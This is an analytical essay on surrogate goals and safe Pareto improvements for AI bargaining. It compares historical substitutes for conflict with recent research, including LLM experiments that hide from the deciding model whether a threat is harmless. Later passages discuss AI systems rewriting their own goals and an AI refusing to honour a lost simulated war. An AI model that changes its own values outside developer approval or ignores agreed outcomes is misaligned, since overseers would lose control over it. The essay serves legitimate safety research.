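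The minimum land value for trial by battle, the fee for the hot iron and the seconds' duty to seek an apology all made a substitute harder to use, which probably reduced the number of fights. Corfield notes that an unknown number of challenges never led to a fight. About a fifth of the affairs in Ahn and colleagues' newspaper reports ended peacefully, with 40 per cent doing so in the North and 11 per cent in the South, where refusing to fight was more shameful.

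## What the precedents suggest for surrogate goals

To count as a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a practice must give each outcome of the old conflict a counterpart in the new one that is no worse for anyone, and both sides must make the same demands as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that one game is an SPI on another exactly when such a matching of outcomes exists. None of the historical practices clearly meets both conditions, though some come much closer than others.

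### Matching the outcomes

In the earlier example, a war over a prize worth 100 does 20 worth of damage to each side, so the winner ends with 80 and the loser with −20. If both sides instead honour the result of an accurate simulated war, the winner ends with 100 and the loser with 0. Each side is 20 better off whoever wins, and neither has to forecast the result.

A combat of champions fails this test because the stronger army may not have the better swordsman. An army that would have come out of the war with 80 can lose the combat and get nothing. On average, an even combat is at least as good for the stronger army as the war only if its chance of winning the war is at most 70%, so it needs a good forecast of the war before it can safely agree. The prospect of a combat also raises the weaker side's demands. That side might have settled for 15 when the alternative was a war worth 10 to it,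 but it will want far more once it can expect 50 from a combat.

A proxy war moves the damage to other people, as the Korean War did. The formal definition of an SPI covers only the parties to the bargain, so an agreement could satisfy it while harming outsiders.

A duel to first blood comes closer. The same two men fight with the same swords as in a duel to the death, so the better swordsman still usually wins, but the loser is wounded rather than killed. (The winner could differ, since a slow but strong fighter might lose the first exchange and win a longer fight.) The Argive proposal of 420 BC was similar in that it let the armies fight but forbade the winners to chase the losers across the border.

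The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example, in which two AI systems negotiate over which values to give a successor. One demands half the say, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under the SPI they make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both try to seize control without doomsday devices. This resembles the limits in Korea more than single combat, since the fight still happens, but without the worst weapons.

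| Substitute | Is each outcome no worse for anyone? | Do demands stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Combat of champions | No, the stronger army may lose | No, the weaker side can ask for more |
| Proxy war | Only for the sponsors | Doubtful, since challenges become safer |
| Duel to first blood | Nearly | Doubtful, since insults and challenges may increase |
| Lottery at the odds of war | On average, if both sides agree on the odds | Only if something holds them fixed |
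| Simulated war | Yes, if it is accurate and the loser complies | Only if something holds them fixed |

The last two rows are proposals with no historical record. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose the lottery in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, assuming that both sides know the odds of the war it replaces. They point out that one side might accept only a lottery at those odds while the other insists on even odds. The two sides could similarly disagree over what to put into a simulated war. In 1904, for instance, Japan would have had to reveal its plans to Russia to get an accurate simulation. Macé and colleagues believe that AI systems could solve this problem by committing to disclose secrets only on agreed conditions.

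### The caravan and the bandits

Vojtěch Kovařík asked why humans do not already use SPIs if they work. People can often partly read one another's intentions, and contracts make some of their promises binding. He suggested that people may use something like SPIs informally, without noticing. For example, they shout at each other instead of throwing punches, or fight with their fists without killing. But he noted that fear of the police might explain this restraint just as well.

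Kovařík had other explanations for the lack of explicit SPIs. Companies might like to replace price wars with something cheaper, but competition law forbids it because customers benefit from price wars. People who make or face blackmail may not want to admit it in a contract. His "wild guess" was a 75 per cent chance that SPIs would turn out to restate informal methods that people already use, with similar benefits and limits.

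The historical precedents partly support the case for surrogate goals. Duellists, feuding families and governments all found ways to fight with less damage, and some wrote down detailed rules. There is less reason to call these practices safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), because making fights safer often seems to have changed how readily people fought.

Kovařík's main objection concerns this change. A caravan carries goods that will earn 10, and feeding its people costs 1. If bandits leave it alone, it keeps 9, and they forage and get 0. If they ambush it and it gives in, goods worth 2 get trampled and the two sides split the remaining 8 equally. After paying 1 for food, each side has 3. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures people on both sides. Now suppose the bandits could carry harmless weapons, and the caravan promised to respond to them as it would to real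 ones. The table gives the caravan's payoff first.

| Caravan's choice | Real weapons | Harmless weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan still gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side gains 1. But the merchant who sends out the caravan also knows about harmless weapons, and he gets 9 instead of 4 if he orders it to resist. In the game's only equilibrium, the bandits use harmless weapons and the merchant gives that order. The bandits end with −1, worse than the 3 they got with real weapons. They can't improve on this by going back to real weapons, because a caravan under orders to resist would then leave them with −2.

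The bandits would do better if they could commit first and let the merchant see that they had. They would keep their real weapons, and the merchant would give in. This is one reason a party with a credible threat might refuse an SPI.

This change in behaviour can happen without anyone planning it. If a merchant cannot tell in advance which bandits his caravan will meet, resisting is profitable on these figures once more than half of the bandits carry harmless weapons. Merchants who happen to send tougher caravans then earn more, and others copy them or go out of business. The same process made Hawks more common in the Hawk–Dove game when injuries were milder.

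Both sides can lose when people who live off the caravans leave, even though it may seem good if the bandits give up and take to farming, which Kovařík values at 1. He also considers rangers who live off the caravans and keep the forest free of monsters. If the rangers leave, they get 1 and the caravan, which has to stay at home, gets 0. Each got 3 when the rangers stayed.

### Paying the lawyers

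Oesterheld replied that he and others who work on SPIs already knew of this problem, and that it was avoidable in some settings. In his example, two parties send lawyers to settle a dispute. The parties sign a contract to pay each lawyer only according to the result of the substitute game, counting its harmless clashes as if they did damage. If a client begs his lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would lose money by obeying, even if he knows that no real harm can follow.

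The client can still choose a more aggressive lawyer. Oesterheld doubted that clients could easily tell how aggressive a lawyer was, and thought many would hire the one they always used. Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise.

Trial by battle gives Kovařík some support, because employers paid some champions far more than others, so they evidently judged them before hiring. But a man's skill with a club is probably easier to see than his stubbornness in a negotiation. Oesterheld's arrangement looks most convincing for a single dispute in which both sides had chosen their representatives before anyone proposed a substitute.

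### Demands that ignore the substitute

In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a more general remedy, which it calls *participation independence*. An agent must make the same demands whether or not the other side joins the SPI, so the other side loses nothing by joining. A caravan that surrenders to real weapons but resists harmless ones breaks this rule, and bandits who can read its orders will bring real weapons.

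A caravan that resists everybody keeps the rule, since it treats all bandits alike, but it is more stubborn than it would have been if nobody had invented harmless weapons. The agenda therefore has a second condition, *foreknowledge independence*. The agent's demands must be the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part. An AI might demand 60 per cent whether or not its opponent joins, but only because it expected the opponent to join. If it would have demanded 50 per cent had it known the opponent would not join, it meets the first condition and fails the second.

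The Center has not decided whether the second condition is necessary. One reason to take it seriously is that moral hazard in the historical cases was mostly of this second kind. If the decline in deaths made London gentlemen more willing to duel, it was because everyone knew that duels had become safer. They did not base their demands on whether a particular opponent had agreed to use pistols. A rule about individual opponents would not have changed that general expectation.

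It may help for an AI to acquire a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, because it then has something to lose if a threat against that goal succeeds. If it sets its demands first, it does so with no stake in the new goal. Sponsors of proxy wars were in much the same position, since they could encourage large demands and leave others to suffer if bargaining failed.

It may also help to keep the decision-maker from knowing that the threat is harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tried this with language models, using 101 invented scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount. An agent with the right surrogate goal should give in equally often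 to both threats.

Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The first step detects a threat to burn money, and the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat. The third receives only the rewritten version and decides how to respond, so it can't take into account that the burning would do no harm. Some duellists' seconds used a cruder version of this method when they secretly loaded the pistols without a ball, so that both men behaved as if the danger were real.

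Further training on examples worked as well as the three-step method on threats but had more side effects. In scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, this training changed the models' choices by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-step method. These are early results from models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiments measured only the target's responses. No opponent had to choose which threat to make, so the results don't show that a surrogate goal would draw threats away.

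In a third approach, the bargainers still bear the full loss, but they pay it to someone else instead of destroying it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a game of chicken. If both drivers dare, they crash and get −9 each, while every other outcome gives them a combined 6. They agree to make their choices on paper. If both write "dare", they carry out one of the harmless outcomes and pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9 as before.

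The outsider has bought the right to this payment in advance. If each driver dares one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the payment comes due one time in 36 and the right to it is worth two-thirds of a point. The drivers share the price however they play, so they gain from the sale but still have as much reason to swerve. Wergild also turned destruction into payment, but the silver went to the other side, and paying it may have been much easier than losing a son. The arrangement works only if the drivers don't see the price until they have played, and don't commit themselves to daring before the sale to make the right look more valuable.

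### What AI systems may have and lack

AI systems might be able to prove what they will do, which human bargainers have rarely been able to do. In 1283 two kings drew up elaborate terms for their combat at Bordeaux, but neither could check whether the other meant to keep them. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that tools for inspecting a system's internal workings might let others verify its commitments, or that a system might hand its bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal.

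Macé and colleagues show that if such proofs were perfect, each side could have its own reasons to adopt an SPI that protects both from the worst outcomes. If both would rather yield completely than suffer annihilation, they avoid annihilation, even if they never agree on what is fair. The result requires both sides to commit independently and to know every possible payoff. Each must also believe that adopting the SPI won't make the other bargain harder. The historical cases suggest that this belief is optimistic, but they don't test it closely, because nobody in them could offer a milder fight only to opponents who had kept their demands unchanged.

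A promise may sometimes work with weaker proof, where others can check it only by watching what happens. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such promises, including promises not to use certain options. The ban on nuclear weapons in Korea was a tacit promise of this kind. Such promises still need something to deter a breach, since the other side discovers a breach only afterward.

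AI systems might also be able to change what they care about. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that comes to dread the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. Humans can hardly do this on purpose. Baumann mentions anger at the burning of flags or holy books as a possible human case, but calls the comparison debatable.

The duel of honour may be a closer comparison, and it is a discouraging one. Concern for honour gave people something new to fight over without making their other conflicts harmless. Gentlemen cared intensely about symbolic injuries and responded to them by shooting at each other. Congressman Cilley, for example, died in a duel because he had declined to accept a note.

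Developers also have good reasons not to let an AI rewrite its own goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that a strict ban could rule out surrogate goals in an emergency when no human is left to approve them, and suggests a narrow exception. But whoever checks the system would have to distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones.

AI systems, however, may lack much of what made substitutes for conflict work among humans, such as a reputation to protect, relatives in both camps or a sheriff to enforce the verdict. DiGiovanni's model leaves out reputation and private information, although he thinks adding private information would not greatly change which remedies look promising. An AI that has lost a simulated war may still control its weapons, like an army that has lost its champion. Courts could enforce agreements between companies' AI systems by holding the companies to them,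 but they could do much less about systems that work for rival governments.

### Lessons for design

The cases support some design lessons directly. For others, they show a danger but not whether the proposed remedy would work.

| Lesson | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Change what losing costs, not who is likely to win | Armies with good odds had reason to refuse even combats; first-blood duels kept the same fighters and weapons | Supported by cases |
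| Choose results and limits that everyone can recognise | The dispute at Thyrea; the simple limits in Korea | Supported by cases |
| Secure the loser's compliance beforehand | Stakeholders held the bets at stickball; Ethiopia kept Badme | Supported by cases |
| Count the harm to outsiders | Korea and Afghanistan | Supported by cases |
| Set demands as if the substitute did not exist | Duels suggest the danger, but no case tests the rule | Conjectural |
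| Hide from the decision-maker that a threat is harmless | Unloaded pistols; tests on older language models | Conjectural |
| Make the surrogate goal matter only under threat | Honour led to quarrels of its own | Conjectural |
| Keep surrogate threats as costly to make as real ones | Guns upset the Enga's customs | Conjectural |

For the seventh lesson, Baumann proposes a trigger under which the agent would dislike platinum spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which he considers quite difficult.

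The last lesson is that a surrogate goal can change how attractive threats are. If surrogate threats take fewer resources to carry out than real ones, people will make more of them. If they take more, people will go back to real threats, or punish the agent for adopting the goal. Even a good balance may not last. If the surrogate threat is to make platinum spheres, for example, better mining could make them cheap. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate threat so that the resources it takes rise and fall with those the original threat takes. This would be hard to arrange when the two sides know different things about what each threat takes, and *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann) treats private information as one of two main obstacles.

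The parties also have to agree on which SPI to use. In 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of SPI on random two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size. Allowing the players to pay each other made SPIs much more common, but tended to make it harder to choose between them, because each player could hope for a larger share of the gain.
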